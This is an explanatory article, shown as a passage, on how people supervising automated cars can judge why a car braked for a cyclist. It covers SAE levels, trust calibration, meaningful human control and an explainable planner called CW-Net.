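# Human supervision of automated vehicles: when identical braking calls for different trust and intervention

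## What a person supervising an automated vehicle can see and do

Automated vehicles are cars and trucks whose software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. Nearly every model a private buyer can get in 2026 still needs a supervisor, a person responsible for watching the vehicle and stepping in when the software gets something wrong. The supervisor is usually the driver. In a test vehicle, the developer pays a safety driver to do the same job.

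Suppose such a car is travelling down a city street at 50 km/h with the software in control. A cyclist pulls out from behind a parked van, and the car brakes and stops two metres short of her. The person at the wheel has done nothing. A few hundred metres further on, the person sees another cyclist and must decide whether to let the car handle that one as well.

When an automated car makes a clean stop near a cyclist, the person supervising it feels the braking but not its cause. Whether the stop is a good reason to trust the car depends on that cause. The software that plans the car's path may have slowed for the cyclist. It may instead have failed to account for her, so that a separate emergency system had to brake. Or the car may have braked for a hazard that did not exist, and the cyclist happened to be there.

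### Who drives and who watches

The usual scale for dividing the work between person and software runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation under all conditions). It comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, a body of vehicle engineers. Only Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter for supervision.

At Level 2 the software steers and controls speed, but the human is still the driver. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the human's role as "You drive, you monitor". A carmakers' guide with the same title, from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, says the driver has to be ready to take control "with or without warning". At Level 3 the software does all the driving under limited conditions. The person may look away, but must take over when the car signals. At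 Level 4 the software drives within a limited service area and needs no human fallback, so the people inside are passengers.

An SAE level applies to the feature that is switched on at the moment, so one car can offer a Level 2 feature in town and a Level 3 feature on the motorway. A person also keeps their role whatever they are doing. SAE International points out that a driver who stops watching the road under Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it".

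A Level 2 car is supposed to have a person supervising it all the time. A Level 3 car in normal operation has a person on standby. A Level 4 car may have nobody on board who is responsible for it, though the operating company may have staff who can help remotely. During testing, a safety driver in a prototype robotaxi has to watch constantly, as in a Level 2 car, although the developers hope to make this unnecessary.

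### What is on sale and in testing in late 2026

Carmakers have gone back towards Level 2, which requires constant supervision, although a few years ago it seemed that Level 3 might be the next step. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) attributes this to cost, weak demand and above all liability, which falls on the manufacturer from Level 3 upwards. The German Level 3 systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved motorways. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported in November that BMW had left its Level 3 system off the facelifted 7 Series, and S&P Global expected Mercedes to drop its own from two facelifted models.

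Level 3 automation is still available in a few limited areas. In December 2025, China approved its first two Level 3 models for sale, a Changan limited to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing and an Arcfox limited to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives China permit to test Level 3 system*. Volkswagen's permit covers only testing in Hefei.

Supervised Level 2 systems have moved from motorways into city streets, where they encounter cyclists. Tesla counted 1.74 million paying customers for its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). Version 15 began reaching US cars in November. In Europe the product is now called Tesla Assisted Driving, after Germany objected that the old name was misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla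 drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). On 4 December Tesla announced an urban version for China that responds to pedestrians and bicycles. Tesla tells drivers there to keep both hands on the wheel and be ready to intervene at any time, according to Global Times' *Tesla to roll out driver-assistance features in China*.

Mercedes is introducing a city system that requires hands on the wheel and a motorway system that does not. Selected customers in California will get both in December, and the rest of the United States will get them in spring 2027 (DeMattia, 2026, *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*). General Motors already sells Super Cruise, a hands-free motorway system that tracks the driver's gaze and switches off when the driver looks away from the road (Albergotti, 2025, *GM takes self-driving competition to a new level*).

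Tesla's robotaxi service covers parts of six US metropolitan areas. In the San Francisco Bay Area, California requires a safety driver in every car (UA.News, *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US*, 2026).

### From the sensors to the brakes

The driving software in most of these vehicles runs in steps that repeat many times a second, starting with signals from the sensors. The Mercedes city system has ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors, according to Gazzetta's *H Mercedes-Benz προσφέρει πλέον οδήγηση χωρίς χέρια στο τιμόνι*. Perception software turns the signals into a description of the scene, such as a cyclist 30 metres ahead moving left. The planner uses that description to choose the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. The controls turn the plan into steering angle, motor power and brake pressure.

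Some developers do not clearly separate these stages. Tesla trains one "end-to-end" network to drive from camera images, and such a network need not contain a list of objects that an engineer could read. It still produces a path and a speed, so it has a planner in the broad sense, but nobody can find a component in it labelled "planner".

Backup braking is a safety system separate from the chain. It checks whether the vehicle is about to hit something and stops it if so, whatever the planner has chosen. Ordinary cars have had a version called automatic emergency braking for years. Mercedes pairs Nvidia's driving software with a safety layer called Halos, according to Webtekno's *Mercedes, Otomobilleri İçin Yeni Otonom Sürüş Teknolojisini Duyurdu*.

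The SAE standard excludes automatic emergency braking from its levels because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. From Level 3 upwards, however, the standard includes crash avoidance in the driving system. At Level 2, the driver therefore supervises a car in which two systems can apply the brakes, but only one is classified as driving automation. Under the standard, driving automation may share hardware and software with other vehicle systems, so if both braking systems depend on the same camera, its failure can disable both at once.

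Different parts of the system can therefore cause a stop, all by applying the same four brakes. If perception detects an object that is not there, the planner may brake for it, which is one cause of phantom braking (braking without a real hazard). The planner may also slow for a real cyclist, or for a red light beyond her. Backup braking may override the planner.

### What shows and what stays hidden

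The supervisor can see the road, although mirrors have blind spots and parked vans and darkness can hide parts of it. They can feel the car's motion, including when it starts braking and how hard. The car also provides warnings and a display.

A Level 3 car has to request a takeover when it reaches its limits, so the absence of a warning gives the driver some reassurance. At Level 2, the driver must act even when no warning comes, and can infer very little from its absence.

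Displays have become more elaborate, but they don't necessarily show more about why a car acts as it does. Tesla's older screen showed computer graphics of the cars, lanes and objects that FSD had detected. Version 15 replaces these with Reality View, a realistic generated video of the surroundings from a virtual camera above the car. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports Tesla's statement that the network that drives the car also produces this video, with arrows for planned turns and pins for planned parking spots. This helps a driver see where the car is going, but it doesn't establish why the car has just braked. A cyclist can appear in the video without having affected the decision to brake.

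The supervisor cannot see whether the perception system detected the cyclist or how early, what speed the planner had chosen, or which system triggered the braking. Showing any of this requires a special display, like the one engineers built for the road test reported in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024).

### The possible interventions and the time for them

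An intervention is any act by which the supervisor overrides or limits the automation. During a drive, the supervisor can brake, steer, accelerate or switch the system off. Before the next difficult street, the supervisor can also engage the system at a lower speed or leave it off. At Level 2, the driver makes all these decisions. Under the SAE role table, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver determines when the system should be on, and the system disengages immediately on request.

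Drivers can seldom rely on the car to learn from their interventions, but there are small exceptions. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 15 can slow for speed cameras, and the driver can cancel the slowdown by pressing the accelerator. If the driver does this twice at the same camera, the car stores the location and stops slowing there, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026).

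How long does the supervisor have? For Level 3, SAE International (2016), in an earlier edition of the standard, has the system keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it requests a takeover. Level 2 comes with no such allowance, but some arithmetic gives a feel for it. From 50 km/h, a car that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 32 metres to stop. Braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 12. A driver who expects the car to brake gently for a stationary obstacle can first suspect trouble at 32 metres, when nothing happens, and must have the brakes fully on by 12. The car covers those 20 metres in about 1.4 seconds. In general the window is

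t = (v/2) × (1/a_gentle − 1/a_hard),

where v is the speed and the two a's are the rates of braking. It grows with speed, to about 3.8 seconds at 130 km/h. Into it the driver has to fit noticing that the car is not slowing, concluding that it is not going to, and moving a foot.

A cautious driver can brake earlier, but then she doesn't find out what the car would have done, so she learns nothing about how it will respond to the next cyclist. Decisions made between hazards, such as choosing a lower speed, have no such deadline and depend almost entirely on what the driver believes about the system.

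### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the supervisor's belief that the automation will handle a situation. Reliance is leaving the automation in control without checking or intervening. The distinction comes mainly from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which later research on vehicles still draws on. More precisely, they define trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs and is held "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. For example, people may trust a machine but leave it off because turning it on is too much trouble.

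Calibration is the match between the supervisor's trust and what the automation can do in the current situation. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the automation's capability, which leads to misuse, and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it, which leads people to give up automation that would have helped them. The aim is therefore good calibration rather than more trust. For example, a driver who trusts a poor system very little is well calibrated.

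Their review also distinguishes trust in one function of a system from trust in the whole system, a distinction that closely fits the cyclist case. If the backup braking stopped the car, the driver has reason to trust the backup somewhat more and the planner much less. If she has only a general level of trust in the car, she cannot make both adjustments, and the safe outcome will probably raise that trust.

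Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information that trust can rest on: performance (what the automation does), process (how it does it) and purpose (what its designers built it for). The stop is information about performance, whereas an explanation of the stop would be about process. People readily infer one from the other, but that inference is unreliable here.

A mental model is the supervisor's working picture of what the vehicle responds to and how it will behave. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) reports that drivers build this model from manuals, gossip and experience, and that the variety of situations they experience matters more than the distance they drive. It describes an on-road study in which 15 people drove ten times over two months with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance to the car ahead. Their trust rose steeply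 after the first drive and levelled off by the fifth. Limitations that drivers have read about but never met on the road tend to drop out of the mental model. The study was small, but the pattern suggests that an owner's manual may not be enough to keep drivers aware of a system's limitations.

Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. Walker and colleagues note that many writers use the word as a synonym for overtrust. The two should be kept separate because a bored or tired driver can stop watching without overtrusting the car. The definition also depends on a failure rate that drivers have no good way to learn. Tesla reports about 6 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged, a figure that no independent body has audited. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures the software and a supervising human together, so it leaves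 out software failures that drivers corrected, such as when a driver braked for a cyclist and prevented a crash.

### Why monitoring is a hard job to give to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem and discusses industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can, which leaves the operator mostly to watch for rare faults and take over when they occur. Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to both tasks. Studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Manual skill fades with disuse, yet a takeover is likely to happen in abnormal conditions that require more skill than usual. An operator who has to act quickly must also rely on minimal information, because there has been no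 time to work out what the process is doing.

She also argued that no human can check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, because the computer decides faster and takes more factors into account. Like the driver behind the cyclist, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

Not all of this applies to driving. A city street is more interesting to watch than a control panel, though only experiments can show whether drivers do keep watching it. A driver who already knows the street can also spot some errors at a glance. But the driver has less time than some plant operators, who have minutes to work out what is wrong.

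Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, and backup braking is such a response. But she also worried that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until it is beyond control, and she concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. When backup braking makes up for a planner's error, it protects the cyclist, but it also hides the error from the person responsible for noticing it, unless something in the car indicates that this happened.

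## Why the same braking can justify different responses

At least five causes can produce exactly the same deceleration, and they call for different responses.

| Cause of the braking | What follows for the next street | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| The planner recognised the hazard | The car will probably cope with similar hazards in similar conditions | Leave the automation in control and keep watching |
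| Only backup braking caught the hazard | The planner may miss the next one too | Let the stop finish, then take over or choose a lower speed where similar hazards are likely |
| False detection (phantom braking) | The car may brake for nothing again, perhaps with someone close behind | Check the road and mirrors, then get the car moving |
| A real hazard that the supervisor has missed | The car detected something that the supervisor did not | Leave the stop alone and look for the hazard |
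| A rule or route reason, such as a red light | Nothing follows about cyclists or other hazards | Leave the automation in control, unless it has the rule or route wrong |

The supervisor should let the car stop whether the planner or the backup triggered the braking. Which one did matters afterwards, when she decides whether to let the car handle the next cyclist. Whether the car braked for a false detection or a missed hazard matters immediately, because she should get the car moving in the first case but must not in the second.

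How hard a vehicle brakes is one clue to whether its planner or its backup braking is responding. A planner that detects a cyclist early will usually slow gently, while backup braking starts late and has to be hard. But when a cyclist pulls out from behind a parked van, even a good planner has to brake hard, so braking force doesn't distinguish the two when the supervisor most needs it to.

Drivers can also easily credit a car with responding to a hazard when it stopped for another reason. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla drivers, distinguishes four levels of reasons that a car's behaviour might match: moral (respecting regulations), strategic (going home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering). A car that stops at a red light with a cyclist just beyond it has responded to a regulation, and might have stopped in the same place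 without the cyclist. Real stops can be just as puzzling, as *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* shows with a cyclist, a traffic cone and a parked car.

### An illustrative calculation

How much should a run of good stops change what a supervisor believes? The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from a real car.

The supervisor starts out 90% sure that the planner accounts for cyclists. The alternative, at 10%, is that the planner ignores them and only the backup acts. At low speed the car makes a clean stop with probability 0.999 if the planner accounts for cyclists and 0.99 if only the backup acts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

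odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the planner accounts for cyclists) / P(evidence if it does not).

The supervisor's odds start at 9 to 1. Each clean stop multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, so ten clean stops bring them to about 9.85 to 1, which raises her belief from 90% to about 91%. The change is small because a car with only its backup would very probably have made all ten stops cleanly too.

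Now give her a display of what the planner is responding to. As the car stops for another cyclist, the display shows almost no cyclist signal. Suppose that such a reading has a probability of 0.10 if the planner accounts for cyclists and 0.95 if it does not. The odds fall to about 1.04 to 1, and her belief falls to about 51%. (The stop itself, if clean, would raise that by a fraction of a point.)

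The road ahead is faster. At the higher speed, say, the car fails to stop for a cyclist with probability 0.001 if the planner accounts for her and 0.05 if only the backup acts. Weighting these probabilities by the supervisor's beliefs gives an expected chance of failure of about 0.0055 before the reading (0.91 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.05, with the beliefs shown rounded) and about 0.025 after it.

Whether that is too high depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let a collision cost 100 times as much as a needless intervention, and let p be the chance that the car would fail. Leaving the car in control costs 100p on average. Intervening costs 1 − p, because the intervention is needless only when the car would have coped. Intervening is therefore the better choice when

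100p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/101, or about 0.01.

The expected chance of failure was below this threshold before the reading and is above it afterwards. The supervisor should at first have let the car handle the faster road, but now she should slow the car down or take over before reaching that road.

| Evidence | Belief that the planner accounts for cyclists | Expected failure at higher speed | Better choice |
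|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.0059 | Leave the car in control |
| Ten clean low-speed stops | 91% | 0.0055 | Leave the car in control |
| The same, then almost no cyclist signal on a good display | 51% | 0.025 | Intervene |
| The same, then almost no cyclist signal on a poor display | 90% | 0.0057 | Leave the car in control |

A botched low-speed stop is ten times as likely when only the backup acts (0.01 against 0.001), and the reading from the good display is about as informative as seeing one such stop. The display gives the supervisor this information without requiring a near miss.

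The poor display differs from the good one in a single number. When the planner does account for the cyclist, the signal is nearly absent 10% of the time on the good display and 90% of the time on the poor one. On the poor display, this reading is therefore almost as likely when the planner accounts for the cyclist (0.90) as when it does not (0.95). The reading lowers the supervisor's belief that the planner accounts for the cyclist only from 91% to 90%, and the right action stays the same. With the other numbers unchanged, the reading changes the decision as long as the figure that differs between the displays is below about 0.43, so a display can be fairly unreliable and still be useful. The supervisor cannot learn this figure from the driver's seat, so somebody has to test the display against what the planner actually does.

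The decision depends just as much on how much worse a collision is than a needless intervention. With these failure chances, the good display changes the decision only if a collision is between about 39 and 180 times as bad. Below that range she should leave the car alone whatever the display shows, and above it she should always intervene. Most people would consider injuring a cyclist far more than 180 times as bad as a needless slowdown. On that view, the supervisor of this imaginary car should take over on the faster road without consulting any display. Real cars presumably fail much less often, which moves the range up. If every failure chance at the higher speed were a thousand times smaller, the range would run from about 40,000 to 180,000.

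The calculation also assumes that an intervention always works. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an expected-value analysis in NASA's technical archive, makes the comparison fairer by counting misses and false alarms for the human as well as the machine. If the supervisor would prevent only a fraction s of the collisions, the threshold rises to roughly 0.01/s. Once s drops below about 0.4, even a belief of 51% no longer justifies stepping in. A driver who lowers the speed before reaching the street can expect to prevent most collisions, but one who waits until the car fails to slow may have little more than a second to act and is much less likely to succeed. Knowing the cause of a stop is therefore most useful for decisions made before the next hazard.

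### Overriding a stop for a hazard out of view

A supervisor can also trust the car too little. For example, the car might stop for a cyclist coming out between two parked vans, whom its sensors detect but the supervisor can't see. The street looks empty to her. Phantom braking has drawn many complaints, and her car has stopped for nothing before, so she assumes it has done so again and presses the accelerator, overriding the only response that was protecting the cyclist.

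Her reasoning was not foolish, but she treated an empty view as strong evidence that nothing was there. The chance that a stop is false depends on how often this car brakes for nothing, how often it brakes for things she has missed, and how much of the street she can see. An empty view is good evidence on an open motorway in daylight but weak evidence beside a row of parked vans, as in her case.

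Wrongly cancelling a stop can also do far more harm than stopping needlessly. Waiting two more seconds is usually harmless, whereas driving into a hidden cyclist could kill her. A supervisor should therefore need much stronger evidence to cancel a stop than to add one. A needless stop can still be dangerous, since a driver behind may run into the car. MIT News gives the example of a car that brakes inexplicably and blocks the path of an oncoming emergency vehicle, where the person inside may have to react fast.

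*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a convention pilots have for a similar problem. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer by default to the aircraft's collision-avoidance system. They can still override it, and policies set out when they should, for example when the other aircraft's pilot is obviously overriding that aircraft's system. The equivalent for a driver would be to let the car stop, look for a cause, and move off only after checking the places where something could be hidden.

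A display of the planner's reasons helps less here than in the calculation. If the perception software reports a cyclist who isn't there, the planner brakes in response, and a faithful explanation will be "cyclist", just as it would be for a real one. The explanation is still useful if it includes a position, because the supervisor then knows where to look. But she has to be willing to look, and experiments on false alarms offer evidence about whether drivers stay willing.

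### Meaningful human control

The distinction between a good outcome and a good reason for it is also central to a philosophical theory of control over machines. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments wanted humans to keep control of lethal force and moral responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought nobody had defined this control precisely enough. They based their account on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

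The account sets two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Having a human present isn't enough, because a person whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on can influence the system without having enough information to control it.

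Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain what tracking involves. A television viewer sees Federer win the Wimbledon final and switches off, unaware that rain has stopped play and the channel is showing last year's match. Federer goes on to win this year's final too. The viewer's belief that Federer won is true, but it isn't knowledge, because he would have believed it even if Federer had lost. Applied to a planner and a cyclist, Nozick's test of what would have happened otherwise has two conditions. The planner would not have slowed without the cyclist, and it still would have slowed if the cyclist had been in a different position or a different light.

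One clean stop establishes neither. A system can produce a good result for the wrong reason. An image classifier in the paper labelled new photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but it was detecting snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The display in the calculation is evidence about whether the planner responded to the cyclist, which the quality of the stop doesn't show.

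In this account, the "system" includes the people, the rules and the road as well as the machine, so it can satisfy the tracking condition without better software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle unable to interact safely with cyclists could remain under meaningful human control if separate lanes kept it away from them. A supervisor who switches off the automation wherever people cycle does something similar on a small scale.

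She can only do that if she knows about the weakness, which is why tracing matters here. The paper describes a weapon whose programmers know its limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so no one has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. An engineer who knows that the planner handles cyclists poorly and a driver who has felt ten smooth stops could be in the same position. The paper concludes that designers must not make it impossible or unduly difficult for users to check whether a system responds to the right reasons. This is a moral argument for showing the supervisor which part of the car braked, and it applies whether or not such displays improve her driving.

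Tracing is hard to measure. In simulator experiments reported in Suryana's doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), data on drivers' behaviour captured some aspects of tracking in particular events, but tracing could not be inferred from behaviour alone. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) therefore combines behavioural measures with questionnaires and drivers' own comments. In a proposition offered for debate with the dissertation, Suryana claims that operators keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. That is probably too strong, but if it is partly right, a backup that prevents collisions without telling the driver may also weaken her sense of responsibility.

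### Putting numbers on reasons

Tracking requires a car to respond to the relevant reasons, and people on the same road can have conflicting ones. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, tried to make the condition measurable by scoring each path that a car might take:

S(T) = B(w) × Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(T).

Here T is a path, and Fᵢ(T) measures how well the path satisfies person i's reason, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the whole path. The weight wᵢ is the importance given to person i. B(w) penalizes lopsided weights. It equals 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when any weight is zero.

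In the simulation, a car is behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a two-lane road with a 30 km/h limit. There is no oncoming traffic, but overtaking is banned. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants space and no car sitting behind her. The car can stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. When the three people's preferences were weighted equally, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

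That result is odd from a cyclist's point of view, and much of it seems to come from the choice of curves. If distances are in metres and times in seconds, crossing the centre line by one metre reduces the policymaker's score to 0.82 while the car is over the line. Passing the cyclist one metre closer than her safe distance also reduces the spatial part of her score to 0.82. Following her for ten seconds beyond the driver's patience reduces the driver's score to 0.14, and the cyclist's score falls similarly if the car is within her safe distance. The formula therefore penalises waiting far more than breaking the law or passing too close. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that some people, such as the police, may see compliance as all or nothing.

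The winning path also depends on the weights. Staying behind wins when the policymaker has the most weight, and the wide overtake wins when the cyclist does. Small changes in weight can switch the choice abruptly. The penalty B(w) can't prevent this, because for any given set of weights it multiplies every path's score by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The paper does not claim that the closest overtake is right, leaves open how to set the weights, and reports no test yet of whether real drivers and cyclists agree with the scores.

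The method could still help explain a car's behaviour, since an engineer can work backwards from the path the car took to the weights that would have favoured it. It could also prompt the car to change its plan. In the simulation, the car looks for other paths once its score drops below 0.7, a trigger taken from *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025).

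### When reasons leave the choice open

Perhaps no set of weights is correct. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the relevant reasons often make neither option better, and that the options are not equally good either. His example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is the choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Someone can have all the facts, weigh them carefully and still find that either choice would be reasonable. If this is common, requiring machines to follow the balance of reasons will often not settle what they should do.

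Kozlovski considers several repairs and finds that none solves the problem. The system could consider only good reasons, but good reasons often leave the choice open. Moral limits could restrict what the car may consider, for instance by ruling out driving across lawns except in an emergency, but the same problem can arise within those limits. Scoring the reasons would produce an answer only by assuming a unit of measurement that may not exist. He directs this last criticism at an earlier proposal for ranking reasons, and it applies equally to the weights in the overtaking simulation.

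He also doubts explanations that cite a single reason. If a meal-planning program recommends a banana over a pear "because of its creaminess", that is a reason to choose the banana, but the pear has its own merits, and the user still doesn't know why the program recommended the banana instead. Similarly, "slowing for cyclist" doesn't explain why a car slowed instead of passing with a wide gap.

This objection matters less to a supervisor when the car brakes to avoid hitting a cyclist, because the reasons clearly favour not hitting her. The supervisor wants to know whether the planner took the cyclist into account at all, and a single cited reason can settle that if it is the planner's actual reason. Kozlovski allows that such an explanation may be enough to hold someone accountable, since accountability mainly requires ruling out clearly bad reasons. His objection has more force when the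 car has several reasonable options, such as waiting behind a slow cyclist or overtaking her. A driver who takes control to overtake may only disagree with the car about which reasonable option to choose, in which case it would be a mistake to count the intervention as a failure of the automation.

### Is a long safe record enough?

One could fairly object that if a car has stopped cleanly for cyclists for years, its supervisor need not care which component stopped it. *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks* (Zhou and Danks, 2020) gives this objection some support. It argues that the engineers who build a system, the users who work with it, and the people it affects each need a different kind of understanding. Users rarely need to know the algorithm. A user who can achieve all their goals with a black box has no obvious reason to ask for anything else.

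But users need to know the conditions under which the system works. Zhou and Danks call trust based only on reliability "quite fragile", because the user may not know whether a new case falls within the normal range. For example, the wolf classifier made no errors until it mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf.

With these illustrative numbers, after the display has cut her belief to 51%, the supervisor needs to be about 82% sure of the planner before she should leave the car in control on the faster road. About 160 clean low-speed stops would raise her belief to that level, but only because the backup is slightly worse than the planner at low speed. A better backup would make a clean record weaker evidence about the planner. If the backup also made clean stops 99.9% of the time, even ten thousand of them would leave her belief at 51%.

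Clean stops at the higher speed would be much more informative, and about 30 would be enough. But if she let the car attempt all 30, there would be roughly a 40% chance of at least one failure.

A system's record is enough when it covers the conditions ahead. Someone supervising a shuttle that circles one campus at 20 km/h may never need to know which part of it brakes. A driver who turns off a slow street onto a fast road does need to know, and so does one who has only used the system in daylight. Manufacturers could provide this information without a live display, either by publishing the system's record separately for each speed, light condition and type of road user, or by stating plainly that the planner is unreliable around cyclists above a certain speed. Zhou and Danks expect that design documents already contain much of what users need, although these are little help if the developers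 did not test the system fully. A plain warning would be easier to use than a screen the driver has to read while watching the road, but drivers tend to forget limits they have only read about.

### Is a backup stop the system working as designed?

Engineers fit backup braking because they expect the planner to fail sometimes. When the planner fails and the backup stops the car, the design has worked, so it may seem unfair to rate the car lower for that failure. The theory of meaningful human control gives this objection some support because its criteria apply to the whole system. The car as a whole did respond to the cyclist, since it would not have stopped if she had not been there.

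Even when the backup brakes as designed, its activation is a reason for caution, just as a tripped circuit breaker is a reason to check the wiring. The next cyclist's safety depends on how many layers of protection remain. A planner that accounts for cyclists protects her in addition to the backup and the supervisor. If the planner doesn't account for her, only the other two remain, and the supervisor may be watching less closely because he believes that the planner is protecting her too.

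Losing the planner's protection matters more as speed rises. A hard stop takes about 12 metres from 50 km/h and about 31 metres from 80 km/h, so the backup has to detect the cyclist from more than twice as far away. In the illustrative numbers, a failure becomes ten times as likely without the planner at low speed and fifty times as likely at the higher speed. If the planner and the backup share a camera, they may also fail together.

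Backup braking also offers narrower protection than planning does. A planner that accounts for a cyclist can slow the car early and leave her room, whereas a car that passes her with 40 centimetres to spare may never trigger the backup.

A supervisor need not give up on a car after one backup stop. A good planner that missed one cyclist in poor light can produce the same stop and display reading as a planner that ignores all cyclists. To help tell which kind she has, she can use the automation at a lower speed for the next few cyclists and watch the display when one is in plain view. If the signal appears each time, the miss was probably rare. If it keeps failing to appear, and she has reason to believe the display, she should drive the car herself wherever people cycle.

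## A road test that showed drivers the planner's reasons

Engineers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional built a display that shows a safety driver what the planner is responding to, and tested it in a real car. Their method, CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), makes the planner choose its path based on named concepts, such as "Close to cyclist", and shows a percentage for each concept on a screen. In one set of tests, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the cyclist reading stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious, and the engineers later found that the planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist.

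*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* came out as a preprint in November 2024, and *Nature* published a revised version on 2 September 2026. The preprint reports an online user study of 120 people. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the *Nature* version instead has one user study of 39 people and another that analysed 99. Seven of the preprint's nine authors worked at Motional.

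### How the original planner chooses

CW-Net is added to an existing planner that, according to the 2024 preprint, works in five steps. The planner starts from the perception software's description of the scene, s, which covers the car, other road users, the map and the route.

1. A generator proposes a set of candidate paths, τ₁ to τₖ.
2. An encoder H compresses the scene into a list of numbers, h.
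3. A second encoder E combines h with each candidate path. The result, zᵢ, is a list of numbers that describes driving path i in this particular scene.
4. A scoring layer R turns each zᵢ into a single score, rᵢ, which estimates how closely path i resembles what a human driver would do.
5. The planner picks the path with the highest score and passes it to the controls.

The planner learned its scores from 80 hours of expert human driving. Its training used inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a scoring rule that ranks the drivers' choices highest.

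An engineer can inspect every number in this process and still not know why the car braked, because the numbers in zᵢ have no assigned meanings. One of them might rise near cyclists, or near cyclists and lamp posts on wet days, and nothing in the training encourages it to match a concept a person would recognise.

### What CW-Net changes

CW-Net replaces the scoring layer R with two new parts. The first is a concept classifier C, which turns zᵢ into one number for each named concept. The second is a new scoring layer R′, which receives those concept numbers and nothing else:

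cᵢ = C(zᵢ), and r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ).

The planner then picks the path with the highest r′ᵢ. Because the new scores depend only on the concept numbers, anything that affects the choice between candidate paths must do so through those numbers. This is the basis for the claim that the explanations are faithful. A change in CW-Net's concept numbers can change where the car goes, while a separate program that inferred the car's reasons from its behavior could be wrong without affecting the driving.

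Training the two new parts involves two losses, which are measures of error that training tries to reduce. The concept loss compares the classifier's output with labels for the type of scene, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle". This ties each number to one concept. The driving loss compares the new scores with the choice that the original planner made in the same scene. It is a cross-entropy loss, which in its standard form is

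loss = −log( exp(r′_b) / Σⱼ exp(r′ⱼ) ),

where b is the path that the original planner chose. The loss is small when path b scores far above the others, so training pushes the new layer towards the same choices.

This training changes only C and R′. The engineers froze the generator and both encoders, so the candidate paths and their encodings stay the same. This lets engineers add CW-Net to an existing planner without retraining the whole planner. But with the encoders frozen, C can't learn to find information about cyclists if the encoders don't capture any. And because the driving loss rewards agreement with the original planner, CW-Net will drive badly around cyclists if that planner does.

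### What the percentages leave out

The screen in the car showed the concept readings for only the chosen path, but the planner chooses by comparing paths. Suppose there are two candidates, "stop" and "keep going", and R′ adds up the concept numbers. The number for "Approaching stopped vehicle" is 2.4 for the stopping path and 2.0 for the other, and all the other concept numbers are equal. The car stops, and the screen shows the 2.4 as a percentage, which is 92% with the usual conversion, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

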